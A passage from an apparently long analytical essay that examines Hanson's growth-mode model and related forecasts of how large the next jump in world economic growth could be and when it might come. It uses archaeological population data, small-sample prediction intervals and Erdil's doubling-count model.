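| Population in AD 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Doubling time, AD 1 to 1450 | Annual growth, AD 1 to 1450 |
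|---|---|---|---|
| 133 million | 1,980 years | 870 years | 0.080% |
| 200 million | 1,770 years | 1,330 years | 0.052% |
| 300 million | 1,610 years | 2,890 years | 0.024% |

Depending on whether the population in AD 1 was 133, 200 or 300 million, the growth rate after AD 1 varies more than threefold, while the rate before it barely changes. Changing the AD 1 population by a factor of 1.5 shifts it by about 0.6 of a doubling, which is a small share of the five or six doublings before AD 1 but more than half of the single doubling that followed. With 133 or 200 million people, growth sped up after AD 1, and with 300 million it slowed down. Whether growth appears to have been accelerating before industry therefore depends heavily on the population figure for AD 1.

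### Did farmers grow faster than foragers?

Archaeologists also estimate population growth from radiocarbon dates, which they get by measuring how much radioactive carbon is left in charcoal, bone and other remains. More people leave more hearths and rubbish, so a period with many dated remains probably had a larger population. Each measurement gives a range of possible dates, and adding up these ranges produces a curve of relative population over time.

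Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, estimated population growth from 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population grew by about 0.041 percent a year, doubling every 1,700 years. European societies that were farming or taking up farming grew at about the same rate. If the comparison is right, the jump factor from foraging to farming (the ratio of the two growth rates) was close to 1 over those millennia.

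Forager populations can't have grown that fast for long. Zahid and colleagues calculate that 0.04 percent annual growth, traced back from a billion people in 1800, would leave only a few individuals around 50,000 years ago. Growth before then must have been slower on average, so it probably sped up at some point. But the cause may have been the warmer, more stable climate after the ice age, and farming may have made little difference to the long-run rate. In that case, the first jump would be a poor guide to what happens when people invent a better way of producing things.

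Other evidence links farming to faster population growth. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, compared radiocarbon dates with the proportion of young people's skeletons in prehistoric cemeteries, which is higher when fertility is higher. Both measures showed faster growth after farming arrived. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* reports a considerable shift in growth in Kyushu, Japan, about a century after the earliest evidence of rice farming there.

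These findings may be compatible with those of Zahid and colleagues, because a boom lasting a few centuries can end in a crash and leave the average growth rate over several millennia unchanged. The doubling times in Hanson's model are long-run averages, so a temporary boom would not establish a new growth mode.

### How far to trust radiocarbon dates

Radiocarbon curves make early populations look too small and growth too fast, because older remains are more likely to have decayed or washed away. Zahid and colleagues corrected for this, and without the correction their growth rate would have been 0.053 percent. Converting radiocarbon measurements to calendar dates can also create spikes that look like sudden population growth.

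One reviewer of Garfinkel's work distrusted radiocarbon dates as a measure of changes in growth when people are also changing how they live and what they make. A farming village may leave more or less datable material per person than a foraging camp, and either difference could distort growth estimates for the period when farming begins.

Zahid and colleagues checked their result against an existing reconstruction of world population, which gave a similar growth rate of 0.043 percent between 12,000 and 2,000 years ago. That reconstruction doesn't use radiocarbon dates, but its compilers put the error in their population figures at 100 percent. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, write that the prehistoric parts of such global reconstructions are usually "assumed rather than inferred from data".

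Tallavaara and Jørgensen also tested what radiocarbon curves can detect. They drew 5,000 dates from a simulated forager population that boomed and crashed every 50 to 100 years, added realistic errors and built the usual curve. The booms and crashes disappeared, and the curve showed only the long-run average population, which rose and fell with the amount of food the environment could provide. They concluded that forager populations cannot keep growing for long unless their environment becomes more productive. The growth in Wyoming and Colorado might therefore reflect a landscape that supported more game and plants.

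### Slow growth or frequent crashes

Recent forager populations have grown far faster than prehistoric populations did on average. The hunter-gatherers in Gurven and Davison's sample grew by an average of 1.1 percent a year. At 1 percent, a band of 100 people would reach 7.5 billion in under 2,000 years. Recent peace or medicine may explain some of this growth, but Tallavaara and Jørgensen found in tax records that Sámi communities in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries also grew by 1 to 3 percent a year between severe crashes.

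Gurven and Davison calculated what could have kept such populations from growing. In their average hunter-gatherer group, a disaster every 21 years could have done so if it raised child mortality fivefold and adult mortality twentyfold for a year. They thought a combination of causes was more realistic. If women had five children instead of about six and ordinary mortality was 20 percent higher, a disaster of that size would be needed only about every 120 years.

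The long-run population growth rate is a tiny difference between large gains and large losses. Zahid and colleagues estimate that raising lifetime births from 4.11 to 4.15 per woman would have doubled annual growth from 0.04 to 0.08 percent. By the same arithmetic, about three extra births for every 10,000 women would raise growth from zero to Hanson's rate for foraging. A slight change in climate, disease or warfare could have altered the doubling time tenfold, so there is little reason to expect one constant rate over two million years.

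### Plausible ranges

A longer farming doubling time makes the first jump factor smaller and the second larger. Setting only the farming figure in the round set to 1,700 years changes the jump factors from 222 and 50 to 118 and 94. If the foraging figure is also changed to 22,000 years, they become 13 and 94. We therefore don't know whether the second jump was larger or smaller than the first.

The ranges below are judgements based on the evidence above, and the industrial range uses the recent growth figures given earlier. They exclude De Long's starting date of 75,000 years ago and the forager growth measured after the ice age, either of which would make the first jump even smaller. The limits for each jump factor combine the most extreme doubling times before and after the jump.

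| Quantity | Round figure | Plausible range | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging doubling time | 200,000 years | 22,000 to 230,000 years | Starting 200,000 or two million years ago |
| Farming doubling time | 900 years | 900 to 2,000 years | Starting date and early population figures |
| Industrial doubling time | 18 years | 15 to 25 years | Period chosen and adjustment for new goods |
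| Jump factor, foraging to farming | 222 | 11 to 256 | Mostly the foraging doubling time |
| Jump factor, farming to industry | 50 | 36 to 133 | Mostly the farming doubling time |

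## How large might the next jump be, and how wide is the honest interval?

Even exact figures for both past jumps would leave the size of the next one very uncertain, because two is a small sample. Hanson published a range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in May 2000 and a range of 60- to 250-fold for the speed-up in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article. Both ranges show what would happen if one of the earlier speed-ups repeated exactly. He didn't estimate how likely the next speed-up was to fall within either range, so they aren't margins of error.

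### Checking the 2008 range

The 2008 article's doubling time of 15 years implies a forecast of three weeks to three months, but the published forecast is a week to a month. A week times 250 is 4.8 years, and a month times 60 is 5.0 years. These results nearly match, so the discrepancy doesn't look like a slip in one of the divisions. Hanson seems to have started from about five years, which is much closer to the 6.3 years of his CES curve than to the 15 he stated.

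The economist Arnold Kling quoted the article's forecast on Econlib (2008), and his post drew ten comments. One reader asked what it could mean for the world economy to double in a month, but nobody pointed out that the stated figures allowed for a doubling time of up to three months.

### One chance in three

The chance that the next jump falls within the range of past ones is easy to calculate if jumps are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the next is another draw from the same source.

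Take n past jumps and the next one, and rank all n + 1 by size. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so the next jump has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of being larger than all the past ones. It has the same probability of being smaller than all of them. The probability that it lies between the smallest and the largest past jump is what remains:

1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

This result holds for any distribution in which ties don't occur. For two past jumps the probability is 1/3. On the round figures, the next doubling time is therefore equally likely to be shorter than 30 days, between 30 and 131 days, or longer than 131 days. The formula doesn't indicate how much shorter or longer it might be. With three past jumps the probability would be 1/2. An 80 percent chance that the range contains the next jump would require nine past jumps, and a 95 percent chance would require 39.

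The same range is more likely to contain the typical (median) jump than the next one. The range between two independent draws has a 1/2 chance of containing the median, because each draw is equally likely to fall above or below it. It has only a 1/3 chance of containing the next draw, which may itself be atypical.

Hanson's range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks has the same weakness. Its two ends come from the economic jumps, and its middle value comes from animal brain growth. It is debatable whether brain growth counts as a third jump. If it does, the range stays the same, but the probability that the range contains the next jump rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

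His sum of exponentials gives four values, from 0.05 to 4 years. The formula would give this much wider range a 3/5 chance of containing the next doubling time. But two of the four values come from splitting the industrial revolution in two, and it would be hard to argue that half of one changeover is exchangeable with a whole one.

The order of the jumps might also matter. On the round figures, the second jump was smaller than the first, and a commenter on Econlib argued that later spurts must be smaller in percentage terms because the early ones started from almost nothing. If the base-2 log of each jump is 2.15 smaller than that of the last, the next will be about 3.5, which means growth would speed up 11-fold and the economy would double every 1.6 years.

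The jumps could just as well have been getting larger. If doubling times were 22,000 years for foraging and 1,700 for farming, both within the plausible ranges, the jump factors were 13 and 94. If that trend continued, growth would speed up nearly 700-fold and the economy would double in under ten days. Exchangeability is a reasonable default only because even the direction of the trend is unknown.

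### A prediction interval from two numbers

Anything more informative than the one-in-three result requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution, usually that the log jumps follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean and standard deviation. Log jumps make more sense here than jump factors because each jump multiplies the growth rate. With the raw factors of 222 and 50, even a 50 percent interval would run from −13 to 285, and a negative jump factor is meaningless.

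The prediction interval for the next value is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the past values. Under the square root, the 1 allows for the variation of the next jump itself and the 1/n for error in the estimated mean. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the fact that s is also only an estimate. With two past values there is one degree of freedom, the smallest number possible, and the multiplier is 1.00 for a 50 percent interval, 3.08 for 80 percent and 12.71 for 95 percent. If the standard deviation were known exactly, the multipliers would be 0.67, 1.28 and 1.96.

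The two log jumps on the round figures are 7.80 and 5.64. Their mean is 6.72 and their standard deviation, s, is 1.52, so s × √1.5 is 1.86. The last column of the table starts from a doubling time of 18 years.

| Probability | Next log jump | Next jump factor | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.9 to 8.6 | 29 to 384 | 17 days to 7.5 months |
| 80% | 1.0 to 12.5 | 2 to 5,600 | 28 hours to 9 years |
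| 95% | −17 to 30 | 1/128,000 to 1.4 billion | 0.4 seconds to 2.3 million years |

The central forecast is a 105-fold speed-up in growth, to a doubling time of 62 days. In one year, the economy would triple at the slow end of the 50 percent interval and grow about 2.6 million-fold at the fast end. The 95 percent interval is too wide to be useful for planning, since it runs from an economy that doubles in less than a second to one that grows at less than a tenth of its rate under foraging.

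The distribution is more informative than its 95 percent interval suggests. It puts about 34 percent on a doubling time of under a month, 46 percent on a month to a year, 11 percent on a year to 18 years, and 9 percent on a slowdown. If the economy does change to a new mode and the other assumptions hold, there is roughly an 80 percent chance that it will double in under a year. With the 22,000-year and 1,700-year figures, that falls to about 62 percent. The distribution gives a fairly clear answer about whether growth would become extraordinary, but not about whether the doubling time would be weeks or months.

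The t distribution also gives a chance of exactly 1/3 that the next jump lies between the two past ones, because independent draws from a normal distribution are equally likely to come in any order. Assuming normality therefore affects the forecast only outside that range.

The extreme figures arise because two values give little information about their spread. A 95 percent confidence interval for the standard deviation of log jumps runs from 0.7 to 49. Anyone who knows some economic history would reject 49, since it would mean that jump factors typically differ by hundreds of trillions. The interval includes it because the formula doesn't use that history.

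### How other fields handle two cases

Medical researchers often face the same problem when they have only two trials to combine. *Climatotherapy in marine and dead sea environments for musculoskeletal and rheumatologic conditions* pooled two studies of pain and found an average effect of −0.47 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −5.47 to 4.53. That interval runs from a very large reduction in pain to a very large increase, and it is only for the average effect. The reviewers warned against relying on a single overall estimate, partly because one study was of osteoarthritis and the other of fibromyalgia. The move to farming and the move to industry differ at least as much as those two conditions do.

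Some researchers won't calculate a prediction interval from two cases. *Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Anxiety, Depressive Symptoms and Psychological Distress* had at most two trials for each outcome and left out prediction intervals as "not interpretable with two studies". *Effects of physical activity-centered programs on mental health in adolescents* did pool two groups of trials, using the multiplier of 12.71, but based its interpretation mainly on the individual studies.

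A single observation from a normal distribution is enough to construct a confidence interval for the mean. Rodríguez's *Confidence Intervals From One Observation* shows that if x is the observation, the interval x ± 5|x| contains the mean at least 90 percent of the time, whatever the mean and standard deviation. The interval is wide when x is far from zero, and it can miss the mean only when x is much closer to zero than the mean is, which is always unlikely.

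The statistician can replace zero with any number a chosen before seeing the data, and the interval becomes x ± 5|x − a|. Suppose the jump to industry, with its log jump of 5.64, were the only one on record. An advance guess of 6 would give an interval for the mean log jump of 3.9 to 7.4, and a guess of 7 would give −1.1 to 12.4. Whatever the guess, the method produces intervals that contain the true mean at least 90 percent of the time, but a better guess usually makes them shorter. Rodríguez remarks that this looks like Bayesianism entering classical statistics, since prior opinion now affects the result.

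The method also works if we assume only that the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, rather than normal, but Rodríguez's multiplier then rises from 5 to 9. Blachman and Machol (1987) worked out separate limits for normal, uniform and Cauchy distributions (the last is bell-shaped with very heavy tails), because in samples this small the assumed shape has a large effect on the interval's width.

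Wall, Boen and Tweedie (2001) proved in *An effective confidence interval for the mean with samples of size one and two* that these methods can give a shorter confidence interval than the t distribution when there are two observations, though their approach gives no improvement with three or more. This is of limited help here, because all these intervals are for the mean of a distribution, and a forecast interval for the next jump has to be wider. Portnoy and DasGupta (2022) trace the first published version to 1962 in *Valid confidence intervals for μ,σ when there is only one observation available*, and describe such results for a single quantity as mainly "an intriguing curiosity".

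### What would make the interval narrower

A forecaster can get a much narrower interval by choosing different doubling times, assuming the spread in advance, or adding a third jump. The table gives the next doubling time under each choice. The CES rows start from a doubling time of 6.3 years, and the others from 18 years.

| Basis | 50% interval | 80% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures, two jumps | 17 days to 7.5 months | 28 hours to 9 years | 0.4 seconds to 2.3 million years |
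| Round figures, standard deviation assumed to be 1.5 | 26 days to 4.8 months | 12 days to 10.5 months | 5 days to 2.1 years |
| Round figures plus brain growth | 25 days to 3.7 months | 9 days to 10 months | 1 day to 7.6 years |
| CES figures, two jumps | 8 to 19 days | 3 days to 7 weeks | 49 minutes to 12 years |
| CES figures plus brain growth | 10 to 17 days | 7 to 25 days | 3 days to 8 weeks |

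The CES figures give narrower intervals because the two log jumps, 7.94 and 7.17, are close together. This closeness is weak evidence that jumps are alike, though Hanson took it as a sign of precision. If the true standard deviation were 1.5, two jumps would be at least this close 28 percent of the time, and the nominal 50 percent interval of 8 to 19 days would have only a 28 percent chance of containing the next doubling time. Even taken at face value, the CES figures support a 95 percent interval of 49 minutes to 12 years, far wider than 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

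The fitted values may also be unreliable. In the comments on *phase transitions and agi*, an essay reposted to the forum LessWrong, one critic who had fitted mixtures of exponentials reported getting totally different parameters for each population. If that is typical, two similar log jumps from a single fit could easily be a coincidence.

Of the methods in the table that use only the two economic jumps, assuming the standard deviation in advance works best, because it removes the large multiplier. An assumed value of 1.5 gives a 95 percent interval of 5 days to 2.1 years, which a planner could at least consider. But the result depends heavily on the assumption. Halving the value to 0.75 gives 18 days to 7 months, and doubling it to 3 gives 10 hours to 25 years. The value of 1.5 is also suspiciously close to the estimate of 1.52 from the two jumps. A forecaster who picks it for that reason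 is treating the estimate as exact and ignoring the uncertainty that the t distribution accounts for.

Medical statisticians can base such assumptions on how much results have varied across many earlier reviews, which helps when a single review contains few studies. *Empirical evidence about inconsistency among studies in a pair‐wise meta‐analysis* includes a review of five trials of a treatment for bone pain. On their own, the five trials were consistent with a variance between studies anywhere from 0.11 to 20.6. Economists have no comparable collection of growth modes, so any assumed spread for the next jump has to come from theory or judgement.

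Adding a third jump narrows the interval considerably. The jump from the 34-million-year doubling time of animal brains to 200,000 years under foraging is a 170-fold speed-up, or a log jump of 7.4. That value lies between the other two, but most of the narrowing comes from the extra degree of freedom, which cuts the 95 percent multiplier from 12.71 to 4.30. The interval shrinks from between 0.4 seconds and 2.3 million years to between about one day and eight years. With the CES figures, it shrinks to between three days and eight weeks, the closest any of these calculations comes to Hanson's published precision. That result requires accepting both a fitted industrial doubling time that the economy has never reached and a jump that starts from the growth of animal brains, which is not an economy.

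### Errors in the past figures

So far the calculations have treated the three doubling times as exact. Errors in the farming figure have an odd effect. They change the two jump factors in opposite directions by the same proportion, so the mean log jump stays the same and the central forecast depends only on foraging and industry:

next doubling time = industry ÷ √(foraging ÷ industry)

With 200,000 and 18 years this gives 62 days, whatever the figure for farming. With 22,000 years for foraging, it gives about six months.

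The width of the interval depends heavily on farming's doubling time, which could plausibly be anywhere from 900 to 2,000 years. At 1,900 years, with the round figures for the other two modes, both jump factors are almost exactly 105, and the 95 percent interval for the next doubling time is 60 to 64 days. Changing one uncertain number by a factor of about two thus narrows the interval absurdly, from millions of years to four days, even though no one has learned anything about the next jump.

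Rounding can have the same effect. Metaculus' *phase transitions and agi*, the original version of the essay on LessWrong, gives doubling times of 100,000, 1,000 and 10 years, each give or take a factor of two. Both jump factors are then 100, so the formula would give an interval of zero width. The essay describes two transitions as the minimum for even a rudimentary sense of how much outcomes vary, and it does not claim such precision.

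With doubling times of 22,000 years for foraging and 1,700 for farming, the 50 percent interval for the next doubling time is 34 days to 2.9 years, and the 80 percent interval is 23 hours to 103 years. This 50 percent interval is probably a fairer guide to the uncertainty than the 17 days to 7.5 months from the round figures, because it doesn't depend on one set of early population estimates being right. But the archaeological evidence allows many other combinations of doubling times, some of which would give wider intervals and others narrower ones.

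### Normality and slowdowns

Two data points cannot show whether log jumps follow a normal distribution. Suppose instead that the logarithm of the log jump is normal, which guarantees that every jump is a speed-up. The 50 percent interval barely moves, to between 15 days and 6.7 months. The 80 percent interval, which was 28 hours to 9 years, becomes 3 hours to 2.6 years. The shortest doubling time in the 95 percent interval is far less than the time light takes to cross an atomic nucleus. The choice of shape therefore has fairly little effect on the middle of the distribution but mostly determines the tails.

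The normal distribution also gives a 9 percent probability to negative log jumps, which would be slowdowns, even though a jump is by definition a change to a faster mode. A crude correction is to remove that 9 percent and scale up the rest. The 80 percent interval for the doubling time then runs from 19 hours to 16 months, and the chance of a doubling time under a year rises from 80 to 87 percent. The correction mostly improves the slow end, because the definition rules out slowdowns but doesn't limit how fast growth can be, and any such limit has to come from physics or economics.

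The correction also makes small jumps look unlikely. According to Metaculus, a new phase is highly unlikely to speed up growth by a factor of less than three. Under the uncorrected normal distribution, the probability of a factor below three is 11 percent, but most of that is the probability of a slowdown. Among speed-ups alone, the probability is under 3 percent.

That low figure partly reflects which changes people choose to call jumps. If world growth rose from 3.5 to 7 percent a year and stayed there, the doubling time would halve and living standards would rise enormously within a lifetime. Economists might well call this a long boom, and it would be small compared with speed-ups of 50- and 222-fold. The two past jumps were chosen because they were huge, so they can help estimate the size of another huge one. They are a poor guide to the next lasting change in growth, which could be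 a modest acceleration or a slowdown. A forecaster has to assign probabilities to those outcomes separately before using any of these intervals.

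## When would the next jump come, if there is one?

Foraging lasted nearly two million years and farming less than 10,000, so the lengths of past growth modes in years are little help in guessing how long industry will last. The number of times the economy doubled in each mode varied much less, with about 9 doublings under foraging and 7.5 under farming. Under industry, the economy has doubled about 10 times so far. Forecasters who want a date for the next jump therefore count doublings, then convert them to years.

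### Doublings instead of years

Forecasting the next jump from the average number of jumps per year gives absurd results. Two jumps in two million years is one per million years, which implies a 1 in 10,000 chance of another in the next century. At that rate, the chance of industry arriving within 7,000 years of the changeover to farming, as it did, would have been less than 1 percent.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* for measuring time in doublings of the economy. Someone in 10,000 BC who knew that the economy was doubling every 4,000 years could have dated the industrial revolution fairly well by predicting that it was "a few doublings" away. Three doublings would have been about right. But nobody then had any reason to choose three, and guessing two or four would have missed by about 4,000 years.

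The economic argument gives only limited support for counting doublings. Hanson suggested that a larger economy has more chances to discover a new mode. If so, an economy twice the size gets twice as many chances a year, so a jump becomes more likely with every doubling and would tend to come when the economy reached a certain size. But that doesn't imply that the size needed for the next jump is eight or nine doublings above the size at the last one.

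The doubling counts are also uncertain. Assuming a starting population ten times as large cuts foraging's count to 5.3. Leaving out De Long's fourfold adjustment for new goods cuts industry's count by two, to about 8, which is between the counts for farming and foraging.

### Hanson's sample dates

In his May 2000 draft, Hanson assumed that the number of doublings in each growth mode is drawn independently from the same distribution. Each past mode's count then gives a sample date for the end of the industrial mode, which is the year when industry reaches that many doublings. He used three versions of this rule.

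| What Hanson counted | If farming's count repeats | If foraging's count repeats | If brain growth's count repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in world product, sum of exponentials | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |
| Growth in world product, CES curve | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
| Growth in the dominant part of the CES curve | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |

The sum of exponentials also gives a date of 1963, based on the 3.2 doublings of its extra 58-year term. The last column uses the roughly 16 doublings of maximum animal brain size over 550 million years.

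The published date of 2066 looks like a slip. The other three dates from the sum of exponentials imply a doubling every 15 or 16 years, and at that pace industry would match foraging's 8.7 doublings around 2050, about one doubling earlier.

Both CES rows come from one curve fitted to the same data. In the first, Hanson credits industry with all the growth in world product beyond what the earlier modes would have produced alone, including growth from the long period when industry was still the smaller part of the curve. By 2000 that count had already passed 9 doublings. In the second, he counts how many times a mode's part of the curve doubles while it is the largest part. Industry becomes the largest part only in 2020, so its count starts from zero then and rises by one every 6.3 years. Nothing in the data supports one rule over the other, but if industry doubles as many times as farming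 did before the next jump, that jump was due fifty years ago under the first rule and is about forty years away under the second.

The second CES rule has practical problems too. Nobody can look up how many times the industrial part has doubled, because it exists only in the fitted curve. The rule's dates also depend on when the changeover happened, and the later changeover that Hanson got from data up to 1900 would make the dates in the last row about forty years later.

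Hanson later used the first kind of count but kept a date closer to the one the second gives. In the blog post *Flexible Law Wins*, he writes that another transition is already overdue by the number of doublings, so he expects one within a century or so. Being overdue doesn't imply a wait of up to a century, so that figure must come from something else, perhaps the other rule or his general judgement. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky reads the range of Hanson's projections as allowing the transition to come as late as the early 22nd century.

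A list of sample dates also gives no probabilities. Someone deciding whether to prepare for a jump by 2050 needs to know how likely one is, and estimating that requires putting the counts into a statistical model.

### Erdil's model

Ege Erdil built such a model in 2022, in the Metaculus essay on phase transitions. He assumed that the number of doublings in a mode, D, follows an exponential distribution with an unknown rate λ, so a mode has the same chance of ending in each doubling, however many it has already had. If λ is 0.1, for example, that chance is a little under 10 percent, and the average mode lasts 10 doublings.

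Since λ is unknown, Erdil started with a prior proportional to 1/λ. It gives equal weight to every tenfold range of rates, so that a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 is as plausible beforehand as one between 0.1 and 1. He then updated it on two completed modes, of 8.9 and 7.5 doublings, and on the 10 doublings that industry has survived. The result can be worked out in four steps:

1. The probability density of a mode that ends after d doublings is λe^(−λd). For the two completed modes together, this gives λ²e^(−16.4λ), because 8.9 + 7.5 = 16.4.
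2. The probability that a mode survives 10 doublings is e^(−10λ).
3. Multiplying both by the prior, 1/λ, gives λe^(−26.4λ). This is the shape of the posterior distribution, which describes what we should believe about λ after seeing the data. It is a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 26.4.
4. For a known λ, the probability of more than x further doublings is e^(−λx). Averaging this over the posterior gives

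P(more than x further doublings) = (26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

The 26.4 is the total number of doublings on record, and the exponent of 2 is the number of modes that have ended.

Erdil got his results by simulation, and the formula reproduces his figure of 14 percent for an end within two doublings (40 years at Erdil's rate of 20 years per doubling). The chance of an end within five doublings (a century) is 29 percent. The median is about 11 further doublings (about 220 years), and the 80 percent interval runs from 1.4 to 57 doublings (29 to 1,140 years).

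In this model a jump is never overdue. Just after the industrial mode began, the same calculation would have given a median of 6.8 doublings until it ended. Ten doublings later, it gives a median of 10.9 more. A mode that outlasts both of its predecessors is evidence that modes last longer than we thought, so the expected date keeps getting later. Hanson took the same three counts to mean that a jump was late.

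Erdil also gives a quicker estimate of around 10 percent per doubling, which puts the median at 7 doublings. That rate is a bit high for his own data, since two endings in 26.4 doublings is 7.6 percent per doubling. If the rate were known to be 7.6 percent, the median would be 9 further doublings and the 80 percent interval would run from 1.4 to 30. Not knowing the rate mostly affects the far end of the forecast, moving the end of the interval from 30 to 57 while the start stays at 1.4.

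### Converting doublings to years

The conversion to years depends on how fast the economy grows. Roodman describes a conventional forecast in which world growth settles at 2.5 percent a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will have less catching up to do. At 2.5 percent, the economy doubles every 28 years, and the chance of a jump within a century falls from 29 to 22 percent. With Hanson's doubling time of 15 years, the chance is 36 percent.

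Growth might slow much more than that. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) cites a projection in which output per person grows by only 0.45 percent a year on average until 2100. If population also stopped growing, the economy would take about 154 years to double, and the chance of a jump within a century would be 5 percent. A slowdown delays the next jump in this model only because each doubling takes longer. That might be right if jumps depend on the size of the economy, but it would be wrong if they depend on something that keeps advancing when growth is slow, such as scientific knowledge.

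We can infer little about the 2040s from today's ordinary growth. Erdil estimates that past transitions became visible less than half a doubling time in advance, and half the time the world economy now takes to double is under ten years.

### How much depends on the shape

With only two completed modes, the assumed distribution matters at least as much as the data. Erdil showed this by trying a Pareto distribution, which has a much heavier tail than the exponential. He applied it to D + 1, so that

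P(D + 1 > y) = y^(−α)

for an unknown exponent α. The logarithm of a Pareto variable is exponentially distributed, so the earlier derivation still works if each count is replaced by the natural logarithm of the count plus one. The two completed modes become 2.29 and 2.14, and the ten doublings survived become 2.40. Their total is 6.83, which takes the place of 26.4:

P(D + 1 > y, given at least 10 doublings) = (6.83 / (6.83 + ln(y/11)))²

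The median is now about 175 further doublings, or 3,500 years if each takes 20 years. The chance of an end within a century falls to 10 percent.

The Pareto version gives about a 25 percent chance that the industrial mode will last more than 9,000 doublings. Erdil preferred the exponential version because modes that long are probably physically impossible. Karnofsky's *This can't go on* shows how soon growth might reach physical limits. At 2 percent growth, the economy would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years, while our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support about three of today's world economies. The economy would reach that size after only 234 doublings. The Pareto version gives a 47 percent chance that the industrial mode will last longer than that, compared with 1 percent for the exponential.

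Physical limits rule out the heavy tail, but they don't show that the exponential distribution is correct. Under that distribution, the lengths of modes have a standard deviation equal to their average, and two modes would be as close in length as 7.5 and 8.9 doublings only about 9 percent of the time. The closeness might be luck, or modes might tend to last for similar numbers of doublings, in which case the chance of a jump rises as industry gets older.

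The table shows how the forecast changes with the assumptions. The forecast in the last row assumes that the counts are draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. It uses the same t distribution as the forecast of the next jump's size, and is conditional on industry having passed 10 doublings. Only the row that adds brain growth uses extra data.

| Assumption | Chance of an end within 2 doublings | Within 5 doublings | Median further doublings |
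|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, prior proportional to 1/λ (Erdil) | 14% | 29% | 11 |
| Exponential, all rates equally likely beforehand | 20% | 41% | 7 |
| Exponential, all average lengths equally likely beforehand | 7% | 16% | 26 |
| Erdil's model without foraging | 10% | 22% | 18 |
| Erdil's model plus brain growth | 13% | 28% | 11 |
| Pareto | 5% | 10% | 175 |
| Normal | 48% | 70% | 2 |

The second and third rows both look like neutral starting points. Treating every rate as equally likely gives a median of 7 doublings, while treating every average length as equally likely gives 26, even though the average length is just one divided by the rate. Erdil's prior avoids this problem because it is the same whichever of the two quantities one starts from. That is a good reason to use it, but with only two completed modes as data, the choice of prior can still change the median almost fourfold.

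The normal distribution lets us express Hanson's "overdue" as a probability. If modes last for similar numbers of doublings, the industrial mode is already unusually old, and the median wait for the next jump is only about 43 years. Under Erdil's exponential assumption, it is about 220 years. Erdil also tried a gamma distribution, which can represent both regular and irregular modes, and reported results somewhat more pessimistic than the exponential's but not very different. He generally uses "optimistic" for early dates, so he probably means that the gamma distribution predicts a later jump.

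### Will there be another jump at all?

Every figure in the table is for the end of the industrial mode, which could end without a jump. Growth could fade to nothing, or a catastrophe could stop it. Erdil treats the end of a mode as a jump because both completed modes ended in one.

In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel argues that if growth has jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50 percent, "depending on the prior used". Laplace's rule of succession, for example, estimates the chance of another success as (successes + 1) / (trials + 2). Foraging and farming each led to a faster mode, which is two successes in two trials, so the rule gives industry a 3/4 chance of doing the same.

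That rule assumes that any chance of success was equally likely beforehand. Suppose a sceptic had instead started with a 10 percent chance that a mode leads to a faster one, and held that estimate about as firmly as ten earlier trials would justify. Two successes would raise it to only 25 percent. Garfinkel's "above 50 percent" is therefore reasonable for someone with no strong opinion, but a sceptic need not accept it on the evidence of two jumps.

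We would have seen the same two successes even if the industrial revolution was the last jump there will ever be. Under Laplace's rule, forecasters grow more confident with every jump, so they are most confident of another just after the final one. To learn how often a sequence of growth modes stops at two jumps, we would need to see sequences that have finished, and the only one we know of is still going. Individual countries don't provide more sequences. Japan's industrial revolution, for example, was the same jump spreading, since it followed Britain's and used its technology.

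Physical limits mean the sequence of jumps must eventually stop, but they don't make industry an especially likely place for it to stop. If the limit is 234 more doublings and each mode lasts about nine, there is room for around 26 more modes. Hanson expected these to pass quickly. Even if the next mode had a slow doubling time of two years and lasted for twenty doublings, it would be over in forty years, and he thought growth would reach fundamental limits within a few decades at most.

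Christiano draws a weaker conclusion from history than Garfinkel does. In the same discussion, he describes acceleration as happening more or less at random, with a significant probability in each doubling of output. Based on history alone, his view of whether growth will take off soon is "maybe, maybe not", which he considers a large change from the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. He also thinks several decades of slower growth have made stagnation more likely.

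A base rate per doubling depends on what counts as an acceleration. *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doubling times since the year 0 of roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, with the current one at more than 20. The doubling time at least halved in four of the nine steps from one doubling to the next. All four halvings came between 1570 and 1960 and are part of the single changeover from farming to industry, so the list contains only one acceleration if only jumps between growth modes count.

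The most recent doublings of the world economy give some reason to doubt that growth will accelerate again. A reader commenting on *Hyperbolic growth* pointed out that the economy grew by about 6 percent a year in 1965, has doubled three times since, and now grows by about 3.5 percent. Earlier in history, with rare exceptions, growth was faster after three doublings. The reader suggested that the highest growth rates may already be behind us. Slower population growth explains some of the decline, and the growth-mode model allows a mode to last for many doublings without speeding up. Still, a fall of this size over three doublings is some evidence for a gradual end to growth, which the two past jumps don't rule out. Roodman's own model predicts further acceleration, but he wrote in the discussion with Garfinkel that he would put significant weight on the possibility that all the episodes of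 acceleration are behind us.

Davidson makes the most cautious case for taking another jump seriously. He argues that because growth has sped up greatly in the past and we don't really understand why, we shouldn't rule out its speeding up again, even after 120 years of steady growth. Counting doublings supports his argument. At about 3 percent growth a year, the economy doubles only five times in 120 years, and if each doubling had a 10 percent chance of a jump, there would be a 59 percent chance of seeing none.

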